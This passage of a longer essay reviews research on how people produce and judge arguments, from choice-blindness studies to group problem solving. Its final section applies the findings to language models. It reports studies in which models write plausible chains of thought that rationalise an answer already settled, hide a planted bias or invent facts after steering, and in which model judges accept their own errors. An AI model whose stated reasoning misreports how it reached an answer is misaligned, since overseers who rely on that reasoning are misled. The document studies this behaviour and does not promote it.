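Comparing how people make arguments with how they judge them is difficult because the arguments they make usually differ from the ones they judge. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs. The study used choice blindness, a technique in which experimenters secretly alter the record of what a person chose. Many people miss the change and defend a choice they never made.

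In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online answered five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down their reason. They then went through the same problems again, one at a time. For each problem, they saw their own answer and a different answer with a reason, supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the rival argument. On the remaining problem, they showed participants an answer they had not given as their own, and presented their real answer and reason as another person's. Participants who had originally been wrong saw the correct answer listed as their own, and those who had been right saw the most common wrong answer listed as theirs.

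Of the people who did not notice, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer shown on screen as theirs. They rejected their argument more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%). The share of this group giving the correct answer to this problem rose from 41% to 62%.

To test whether the earlier participants had improved simply by seeing the problem twice, Trouche and colleagues ran a second experiment with 174 new participants. These participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then saw the problem again, wrote a reason for their answer and could change it before going through the swap. On the second look, they changed 13% of their correct answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference small enough to be chance, and the average score stayed at 2.9 out of 5. They became more selective when they later saw their own reasons presented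 as someone else's.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who said afterwards that they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument (among those who did not notice) | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the correct answer | 41% | 43% |

These people were still mediocre judges. In the first experiment they accepted 59% of the arguments for correct answers and 34% of those for wrong ones. Four in ten of those who had been right abandoned the answer they had justified a few minutes earlier.

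The rejection rates also depend on more than how people judge an argument. Participants may have felt some loyalty to the answer labelled as theirs on the screen. That would raise both rejection rates, so it can't explain why they rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones. But some who had been wrong may have recognised the correct answer when they saw it listed as their own, without finding any flaw in the argument against it. The design can't separate these possibilities.

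A more serious objection is that Trouche and colleagues analysed only participants who said they hadn't noticed the swap, and those who noticed tended to be better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had solved the problem correctly reported noticing, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. In a post named after the paper, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, the science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) suggested that the remaining participants may just not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers.

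Trouche and colleagues regard the 53% as an overestimate, because only about a third of those who claimed to have noticed could say which problem the researchers had altered. They excluded everyone who made the claim to ensure that the remaining participants had certainly been fooled, but this left an unrepresentative sample. The 56% and 58% apply only to people who failed to recognise their own reasons within about ten minutes, and nobody knows what the excluded participants would have done.

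Inattention is a good explanation for a high overall rejection rate, since people who barely remember an answer will give it up easily, but a poor one for why they rejected wrong arguments more often than correct ones in both experiments. The exclusions may even have hidden some of that difference, because most people with correct answers noticed the swap, and those who remained may have included many lucky guessers with weak reasons. The finding that people can tell their own good arguments from their bad ones is therefore better supported than the headline figure, although it rests on small groups (44 people with correct answers in the first experiment and 37 in the second).

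Similarly, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*, the psychologist David Klahr and colleagues found in research on scientific reasoning that people were less sceptical of their own hypotheses and tested other people's more rigorously.

### When the quality of an argument matters

People don't examine every argument they hear from others. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1979 experiment by the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which students heard arguments for a comprehensive final-year exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others heard weak arguments, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. The strong arguments were far more persuasive than the weak ones among students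 whom the exam would affect.

Petty and Cacioppo later built a general theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, around this kind of result. In central processing, people think about an argument's merits, which takes motivation and ability. They can also process an argument peripherally, relying on surface cues such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. Most judgments fall between the two. When a judge relies on surface cues, persuasiveness is evidence of truth only to the extent that those cues are.

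But motivation can also make people judge arguments less fairly. In another 1979 study, the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two pieces of research on whether it deters crime, with almost identical methods and opposite conclusions. Both groups rated the research that contradicted their view as much more poorly conducted. Mercier and Sperber report that people often spend longer on arguments whose conclusions they dislike, mostly looking for counterarguments. They also report that on political questions the best-informed people show the most bias, because they can think of more objections.

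This seems to conflict with the results on logic problems, where disagreement made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A critic who searches a valid proof for errors won't find a real one, so hostile scrutiny mostly removes bad arguments. Almost any study of crime rates, however, has some weakness that a motivated reader can find.

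### Spotting fallacies

A fallacy is an argument that sounds convincing although its reasons are irrelevant or insufficient. A slippery-slope argument, for example, opposes a step by claiming that it will lead to disaster. Mercier and Sperber cite several experiments to support their view that people generally spot fallacies and also respond to how strong an argument is. A slippery-slope argument is reasonable if the step is likely to lead to disaster, and people find it more convincing in such cases.

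Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, asked 58 Finnish volunteers to label short everyday arguments as strong or weak. One fallacious argument was that petting cats relieves stress, so cat owners are more easygoing than other people. The volunteers made few errors. Halfway through, the researchers told some of them to follow their first impressions and the others to think as carefully as they could. The first group answered much faster, but its error rate did not change significantly relative to the careful group's.

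When volunteers answered wrongly, they tended to move the mouse towards the correct button on the way, more than they moved it towards the wrong button when they answered correctly. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri take this as a sign that people can sense a bad argument even while accepting it. Careful thought may still help, because the volunteers did so well from the start that they had little room to improve, and the fallacies were textbook types that three experts agreed were weak.

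Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri also review earlier studies in which people often judged whether the stated reasons were believable and neglected whether those reasons supported the conclusion, sometimes even when explicitly told to assess the connection. People did better when researchers asked them to rate the two things separately. Judging reasons by believability alone would favour draft B of the bat-and-ball example, whose sum is correct but doesn't support its answer.

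Barchfeld and Sodian tested how well people judge the kinds of argument Kuhn had collected. They gave 170 German teenagers and young adults a series of claims, each with four arguments that ranged from an elaboration of the claim to an empirical test of it. One claim was that passive smoking in childhood leads teenagers to smoke. Participants graded every argument on the German school scale. Only 49% of the university students consistently graded the valid, evidence-based arguments above the flawed ones.

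The adults did much better when they picked the best of the four arguments. More than 80% chose one that treated evidence as separate from the theory. Part of this improvement may come from the scoring, since grading consistently is a stricter test than making one good pick. But the improvement also suggests that people find it easier to compare arguments than to rate each one. Only the university-educated adults could explain their choices properly, so many people apparently recognised the better argument without knowing what made it better.

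### Choosing what is easiest to defend

People who already have an answer look for arguments to support it, which resembles fixed-answer selection. When people are undecided, the search for reasons can also determine their answer. The psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky developed this idea in 1993 and called it reason-based choice. People often choose the option they can most easily justify, according to this theory. This is a form of open-answer selection in which the person scores each option by how defensible it is.

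Mercier and Sperber illustrate it with an experiment that Simonson published in 1989. Participants chose between two beers. Beer A was cheaper and beer B was better, and both were popular because the difference in price roughly balanced the difference in quality. For some participants, Simonson added beer C, which cost more than B and was no better. More of these participants chose B, even though hardly anyone has a reason to buy C and its presence should not affect the choice between the other two.

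With beer C available, people can justify picking B by pointing out that it is as good as C and costs less, while beer A has no such easy comparison in its favour. If this explains the shift, the effect should grow when people expect to justify their choice, and it did. Participants also considered such choices easier to defend and explained them more elaborately. But the choices were mistaken, because the beers matched the participants' own earlier stated preferences less well. The argument for B over C was sound, but it had no bearing on whether B was better than A.

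Giving reasons can also make people less accurate. Mercier and Sperber cite one study in which people were worse at predicting basketball results when they had to give reasons, and others in which giving reasons moved people's choices further from experts' ratings. However, some claims in this area have not held up. Early experiments suggested that people choose better after a distraction than after conscious thought, but a later analysis of all the available studies found no overall advantage for either.

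The order in which people look for reasons can also affect what they choose. According to query theory, which Mercier describes, people search their memory for arguments for one option at a time, and the first search interferes with later ones. In some experiments, changing which option people considered first reversed their choices. People may therefore choose the option whose arguments came to mind first.

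### Criticisms of the theory and replies

Claims about why a mental ability evolved are easy to invent but hard to check. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge this but answer that their theory makes predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, the theory would be less plausible if people could easily set aside their bias when thinking alone, or if the bias appeared only during actual disputes.

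Another explanation for some of this behaviour is that people ignore counterarguments because working memory is limited and holding several possibilities in mind is hard. Mercier and Sperber reply that people readily find counterexamples when they dislike a conclusion. They cite a 2002 study of the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule is true. Usually only about 10% of people solve it. The rule in this study said that everyone in a certain group had a particular trait. When the trait was unflattering and participants belonged to the group, more than half chose correctly, compared with fewer than 20% in all other conditions. Limited memory can't account for that difference, since every participant had to work through the same logic.

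Perkins's students pose another difficulty for the theory, which predicts myside bias only where people are arguing. He had told them not to persuade anyone, and they were still one-sided. Mercier and Sperber answer that people thinking alone often prepare for a future challenge. This answer risks counting almost any situation as an argument, which would make the prediction nearly impossible to disprove. But it also implies, testably, that people should become more one-sided once they have stated an opinion or expect to have to justify it. Mercier and Sperber cite several studies in which they did.

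Lord's death-penalty experiment challenges the claim that people evaluate arguments fairly. Mercier and Sperber respond that the participants already had opinions and were really producing arguments against research they disliked. Mercier adds that rejecting a conclusion doesn't prove that someone judged the argument badly, since a person can agree that an argument is good and still find it too weak to change her mind. That is a reasonable point, but Lord's participants rated the quality of the research, and they rated nearly identical methods differently. Whether one calls this biased evaluation or biased production, their ratings would mislead anyone who relied on them to tell which study was better.

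Barchfeld and Sodian's results pose a different problem for the theory. They suspected that people offer explanations in place of evidence because they don't clearly distinguish the two, and expected these people to have the same trouble when judging arguments. Many did. Mercier and Sperber blamed the weak arguments in Kuhn's interviews partly on a lack of available facts, but Barchfeld and Sodian had supplied the evidence. A defender could still reply, as Mercier and Sperber do about poor results on abstract logic tests, that nobody was trying to convince the participants of anything. By that reasoning, the fairest test of how well people judge arguments is a real disagreement, and Mercier and Sperber rely heavily on experiments in which groups solve problems together.

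## When does the correct answer win a group discussion?

In the experiments Mercier and Sperber rely on, researchers compare the answers people give alone with those they give after discussing the problem. Discussion often helps a great deal, but not always. The psychologist David Moshman reviewed this research and concluded that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less.

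### The Wason selection task

The best-known of these problems is a puzzle Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to name the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

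The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K and the 4 are irrelevant because the rule allows a consonant to have any number behind it. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. They look for cards that could fit the rule and overlook the 7, which could prove it false.

About 9% of people solve the task alone. When Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% solved it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two later comparisons with smaller gains. Success rates were 9% alone and 50% in groups in one, and 20% and 63% in the other, which was from Japan.

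Members who already knew the answer can't account for all of this. If 9% of people solve the task alone, a random group of five contains a solver only 38% of the time (1 − 0.91⁵), so some of Moshman and Geil's groups must have worked out the answer together. The Japanese result can be explained without this, because when 20% of people solve the task alone, a group of five contains a solver 67% of the time.

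Few people expect gains of this size. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked several samples, including managers and psychologists of reasoning, to estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Every sample underestimated how much better groups would do, and people still underestimated it after solving the task in a group themselves.

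### Truth wins, or the majority does

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied how groups turn their members' separate answers into a joint one. In his truth-wins model, a group gives the correct answer whenever at least one member has it. In the majority model, the group adopts the answer that most members start with, whether or not it is correct. The truth-supported wins model falls between the two, with the group giving the correct answer whenever at least two members have it.

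The table shows what each model predicts for groups of five choosing between two answers. Laughlin's majority model requires two thirds of the members to agree, but the table uses a threshold of three out of five so that every group reaches a verdict.

| People who are right alone | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 97% | 84% |

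Under the truth-wins model, a group fails only if no member has the right answer, so it does as well as best-of-n with a perfect judge. If the majority decides instead, groups make a common error even more often than individuals do. The two models predict similar results when most people are right, so researchers can tell them apart only on problems that most people get wrong.

Laughlin expected truth to win on what he called intellective problems, such as those in mathematics, and majorities to decide matters of taste or judgment. The difference is demonstrability, the degree to which someone can show a correct answer to be correct to a person who did not find it. Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986:

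1. The members share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem.
3. Those who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. Those who have solved it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

The bat-and-ball problem can meet all four conditions. A question about the world's favourite fruit fails the second, because discussion can't provide the survey data needed to answer it. People seem to understand this difference from an early age. Richardson and Keil (2022), in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, asked adults and children aged 7 to 10 how best to get help with various questions. All ages preferred a discussion group for puzzles such as sudoku, while adults and the older children preferred separate answers for questions about what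 is popular.

### Arguments without a confident speaker

A correct answer could also win regardless of its merits, because people who are right tend to be more confident and groups may follow whoever sounds surest. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 still did when it was wrong.

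Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tested arguments without the speaker present. They recorded people justifying their answers to the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles, then printed a few of the justifications. The arguments for right and wrong answers were about the same length, and none included phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". 42 students in Paris answered each puzzle, explained their answer and read one of the arguments.

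In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and in 18 of them (45%) the student switched. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and nobody switched.

A second experiment measured confidence and used a different puzzle. In it, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married. Most people reply that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

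Of 166 online participants who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then justify their new answer correctly. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle switched away from the right answer. Being confident in the wrong answer didn't make people less likely to switch. Of the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference small enough to be chance.

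Trouche and colleagues then tested some simpler explanations. They might have unintentionally picked unusually good arguments, so they drew new ones at random from those that participants had written, and 49% of people with the wrong answer switched. To check whether the wording was attractive regardless of the logic, they kept the argument for "yes" but changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The answer now depends on whether Linda is married, so the argument no longer works. Only 1 of 26 people who had correctly said that nobody can tell changed their answer.

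These results show that people can tell ordinary good arguments from ordinary bad ones, but not what happens when somebody searches for the most convincing defence of a wrong answer, as best-of-n does. One of the printed arguments for 10 cents was essentially draft A, and people who had solved the puzzle had probably already considered and rejected that reasoning. Nobody tested whether an argument like draft B, which appears to check its answer, would have changed their minds.

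At least about half of the people with wrong answers also kept them after reading a correct argument. Discussion, in which people can object and get a reply, worked better. In a third experiment, Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 22 groups that Trouche and colleagues analysed, 11 had at least one member who had solved it, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, one person faced unanimous opposition and convinced the others. In four, no correct member was the most confident person in the group.

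The students then worked alone on two new puzzles with a similar structure. The correct answer to one was "cannot be determined", so repeating "yes" would not solve both. The share who solved both was 39%, compared with 22% who had solved the original puzzle alone. At least some had learned the reasoning and were not just deferring to the group.

### Chains and crowds

For a correct answer to spread beyond a small group, the people it convinces must be able to convince others. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested this with 226 students in 12 groups of 11 to 25. After thinking about a problem alone for five minutes, students in half the groups discussed it with their neighbours. Students in the other groups could look at their neighbours' answers but had to stay silent.

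In the discussion groups, the correct answer spread quickly, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 members had started with it. In the silent groups, it spread no faster than it had while people were thinking alone. One discussion group started with no members who had the correct answer, and none of them found it.

Claidière and colleagues also passed arguments down chains of people online. Each participant tried the Linda puzzle, read an argument for the right answer and then wrote one. The researchers gave some of these arguments to new participants and repeated the process for eight generations. The last arguments were as convincing as the first. Participants often rebuilt the argument in their own words instead of copying it. In a follow-up, 18 of 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument then wrote a complete one.

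However, the researchers made it easier for the answer to spread along the chains by passing on only complete and correct arguments. In the follow-up, only 33% of people who had been wrong could give a complete argument of their own after reading one. Claidière and colleagues' simulation suggests that this is too few for the answer to spread through a population if each person hears only one argument. If 10% of people find the answer alone and everyone hears one argument, most people end up right only if about 90% of those who hear a good argument can pass it on. If everyone hears three arguments, a rate of 50% is enough for about half the population to end up right.

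The popularity of an answer had little influence. When participants learned that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes", nobody who had been wrong changed their mind. Authority had more influence. When the experimenters announced the right answer without explaining it, 39% accepted it, and adding an argument raised this to 78%. But only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer without an explanation could explain it correctly.

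Mercier and Claidière (2021) studied larger groups in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* Discussion might be expected to make such groups less accurate. The average of many independent guesses is often close to the truth because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but people who talk to each other no longer guess independently. At a science festival in 11 French towns, 1,958 visitors in 33 groups averaging 59 people answered one question alone and then discussed it with the people sitting around them.

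| Question | Measure | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda puzzle | Correct answers | 12% | 84% |
| Version of the bat-and-ball problem | Correct answers | 41% | 91% |
| Lifts in the Empire State Building (73) | Average person's error | 55 | 48 |
| Goals at the 2010 football World Cup (145) | Average person's error | 96 | 52 |

On the two puzzles, the majority was right in 2 of 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards, so a vote before discussion would usually have been wrong. The benefit was smaller for the factual questions. The average guess became more accurate in all six groups that discussed the lifts, because most people had guessed too low and moved up. On the World Cup question, the average improved in two groups and got worse in two. Discussion of that question mainly moved extreme guesses toward the middle, which made individuals more accurate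 but barely changed the average.

Mercier and Claidière had no comparison groups that kept thinking in silence for as long as the others talked. Extra thinking time is unlikely to explain the gain on the puzzles, given the results from Claidière and colleagues' silent groups, but it might explain some of the gain on the factual questions.

### When a correct member fails to convince

Trouche and colleagues also gave arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, groups that included a correct member adopted the right answer 14 times out of 15. On the third, they did so only 8 times out of 13. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The correct profit is €20, but €10 is tempting because buying the stamp back at a higher price seems to cancel the first profit.

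The children who were right could add up the four transactions, but the sum doesn't explain what is wrong with the other reasoning, and they often lost to a more confident child. Similarly, draft C in the bat-and-ball example proves that the ball costs 5 cents but doesn't explain what is wrong with draft B. To win a discussion, a correct argument may also need to show why the competing argument is wrong.

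Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), found weaker support for truth-wins even in logic. They gave Argentinian psychology students syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. With factual content, groups were right 78% of the time and individuals 71%. The truth-wins model matched 79% of the groups' answers, truth-supported wins 77% and the majority model 69%.

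But when only one member had been right, the group adopted the correct answer in just 27% of cases. The truth-wins model fitted well mostly because several members were usually right already, and the models make similar predictions for such groups. Since the question was yes or no, some lone correct members had probably guessed and so could not show the others why their answer was right.

A second set of syllogisms had conclusions for or against abortion. Groups again did better than individuals (77% vs. 67%), but this time the majority model matched 48% of the correct group answers and the truth-wins model 21%. Massolo and Traversi speculate that members argued about abortion instead of logic.

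The contrast between the two sets is less clear than it looks. The percentages for the factual set cover all group answers, while those for the abortion set cover only correct group answers. By Massolo and Traversi's count, a lone correct member prevailed in 7 of 17 cases in the abortion set, a higher share than in the factual set. The students also mostly agreed about abortion, with 92% supporting abortion rights.

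### Groups that already agree

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Psychologists call this group polarisation. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) cites earlier research which found that discussion changes people's opinions to the extent that it gives them persuasive arguments. This offers one explanation for polarisation, because nearly all the arguments in a like-minded group point one way. If the members were as one-sided as Perkins's students, they would hear almost five arguments for their shared view for every one against it, and would grow more confident in that view whether or not it was right.

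Shared beliefs can interfere with logic in much the same way. Massolo and colleagues included syllogisms with true conclusions that don't follow from the premises. In one, the premises were that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that not all writers are famous women. This doesn't follow, because the premises could hold even if every writer were a famous woman. Individuals got 61% of such items right, while groups got only 50%. Everyone believed the conclusion, so they probably had little reason to look for a counterexample.

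A group whose members agree on a wrong answer can still find the right one. In the Swiss experiment, three groups solved the Linda puzzle even though no member had solved it alone. But across the Linda puzzle and the children's two easier arithmetic problems, only 10 of 42 groups without a correct member found the right answer, compared with 25 of 26 groups that had one.

### Jurors and news readers

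Many real disagreements concern evidence that makes an answer more likely without proving it. Salerno and colleagues had 192 students listen to a mock trial and deliberate in 32 juries of six. In the trial, a man claimed that chemicals at work had given him cancer. One expert witness described a sound animal study, and the other a poor one with no control group or peer review. Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the sound study.

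In every trial, the lawyers attacked both experts over things like credentials and fees, which are surface cues that people use in peripheral processing. Half the juries also heard about the flaws in the poor study, and deliberation made their jurors more accurate. In the other half, jurors who disliked effortful thinking became less accurate after deliberating, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

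Surface cues also helped some juries reach the accurate verdict. When jurors who already favoured the sound study talked more about the experts' credentials and fees, their juries were more likely to agree with them. This was luck, because the researchers had given the two experts similar credentials and fees. The remarks therefore didn't indicate whose study was better, and jurors on the other side could have made them too. Only 13 of the 32 juries reached the accurate verdict.

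In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) studied news stories, which readers often can't verify by reasoning alone. They asked 111 Italian students to rate two false stories and two real ones from 1 (most likely false) to 6 (most likely true). One false story claimed that mammograms raise the risk of thyroid cancer. The students then discussed some of the stories for six minutes in groups of three on a video call, wrote about the others alone, and rated the stories again.

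After discussion, accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35, on a scale where 6 is best. After writing alone, it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be due to chance. Accuracy on real stories did not improve, and overall it fell from 3.30 to 3.15. Carbone and colleagues think even a weak argument can cast doubt on a story, but only factual evidence can establish that it is true.

Some of the gain may therefore have come from students growing more suspicious of all the stories. Across both kinds of task, their average belief in the false stories fell from 3.14 to 2.78 on a six-point scale, while their belief in the real ones fell by less than half as much. The gap between belief in real and false stories grew from 0.16 to 0.37 points, so the students became better at telling them apart but were still poor at it.

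Students also responded more to accurate partners than to inaccurate ones. Of the 45 whose partners started out more accurate, 30 improved, while 16 of the 44 with initially less accurate partners got worse. In the four groups where everyone had believed the false story, 5 of the 12 members rejected it after discussion. This suggests that polarisation isn't inevitable, but 12 people are too few to estimate how often members of such groups change their minds.

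### Disagreement, demonstration and a first answer

The correct answer won most reliably when somebody in the group already held it while others disagreed, and when that person could demonstrate that it was correct. The evidence that both conditions matter comes mostly from puzzles. In the news experiment, Carbone and colleagues found no significant difference between groups that began divided and groups that began unanimous, but they compared only 37 groups.

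Most of the experiments required listeners to form their own view before the discussion, so the effect of doing so is harder to isolate. People who had worked out the right answer were almost never persuaded by arguments for the wrong one, probably more because they understood the problem than because they had committed to an answer. Massolo and colleagues tested the factual syllogisms with and without a first attempt alone, using different students. Groups that went straight into discussion were right 76% of the time, compared with 78% for groups whose members had first answered alone.

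A first answer may matter more for getting disagreements voiced. Trouche and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson, in which people who alone in their group had the right answer tended not to speak up if they were unsure of it. Carbone and colleagues avoided this problem by having each student present a view in turn before the open discussion.

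## Does a model treat its own arguments as people treat theirs?

A model that writes several rationales and then picks the best takes on the roles that speakers, listeners and groups had in the experiments on people. The human findings apply to it only as far as models resemble people in each of these roles.

### Reasons for an answer already settled

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This reasoning may be a defence of an answer the model had already settled on, even if it reads like an account of how the model reached that answer. In an early demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the prompt towards one answer, and models gave that answer with plausible reasoning that didn't mention the bias.

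Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found similar behaviour without planting anything in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models from six developers 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, where the second question in each pair reversed the first. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

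Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as rationalised only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched its general lean towards yes or no. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Some of these differences may instead arise because rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. The test also misses cases where a model settles on the right answer first and then writes reasons for it, because its answers to the two versions are consistent.

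To catch such cases, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained a probe on each of five small models. The probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, had to predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. In 14 of 20 combinations of model and task, it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On logical deduction the figure was only 69% to 88%, and the written reasoning mattered more, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

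Cox and colleagues then altered the activations to push the models towards the wrong answer. Some of the models invented facts to support it, including that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Therefore I am. I Think*. When they reversed models' decisions about whether to use a tool, the models' reasoning often justified the new decision.

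Larger models also settle early on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a probe and a second model guess the final answer, with the second model seeing only the reasoning so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the probe was right long before the second model. On hard science questions, the two improved together for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that it was still working out its answer. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning that starts out genuine can also become a formality. They cut up to 55% of the reasoning text with almost no loss of performance.

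If a model has effectively chosen "10 cents" before it starts writing, most best-of-n drafts will defend 10 cents, even though each is free to reach a different answer. The judge will then mainly be choosing the best defence of one answer, rather than choosing between answers. The evidence suggests that models settle on an answer in advance more often on recall questions than on problems that need several steps.

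However, models give up a settled answer more readily than people do. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's correct reasoning with a misleading version, every model gave up the right answer more than half the time on one task, spotting anachronisms. The models hardly needed reasoning for that task. None of Trouche's participants who had understood a puzzle gave up the right answer after reading a bad argument.

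### Judging its own work

People rejected many of their own bad arguments once they thought somebody else had written them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a close equivalent on 14 models without special training in reasoning. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

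1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

On average, models recovered from an error in their own reply 64.5% less often than from the same error in a user's message.

Those errors were planted, and the models knew how to fix most of them. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. People in the selective laziness experiments rejected about two thirds of their own wrong arguments, though they could see the correct answer on screen. Still, hiding who wrote an argument seems to help much less when the judge believes the mistake.

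Many researchers have suspected a cruder problem, that model judges favour their own writing. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and preferred them, and that the preference grew with the ability to recognise them.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) think most of this measured bias arises because a model that got a question wrong is likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. They compared how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. In reruns of four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, the judge's uncertainty on such questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. For example, on a reading test, Llama 4 Scout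 voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers.

The effect of authorship was much larger on medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models check their own and one another's wrong answers, without telling them which model had written each one. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each model's errors were.

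These findings may be compatible. In Jin's experiment, models that answered again without seeing their first answer repeated essentially the same error 79% of the time. A model can therefore accept its own mistake without favouring it, because it reaches the same conclusion again. Roytburg's comparison would remove some of this effect, since different models often give the same wrong answer. Removing the author's name can prevent only the errors caused by favouritism, and the other errors do just as much damage when selected.

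Using a different model as the judge should help with both problems. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

If a model is right half the time and 70% of the answers its judge accepts are right, the gain is 20 points. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when the judge was another model in the same family, and usually largest when it came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from judging their own answers, and they accepted more of their own wrong ones. When one model judged another, it accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled the other model's.

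Part of the explanation is that newer models check their work while writing, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1% to 2% from two older families.

A model from a different family isn't automatically a better judge, though. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer. A weaker model from another developer did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

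### Many drafts, few independent opinions

The earlier 94% chance that at least one of four drafts is right depends on each draft being independently right half the time. Real drafts share the model's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 50%, but the chance that at least one of four drafts is right falls to 67%.

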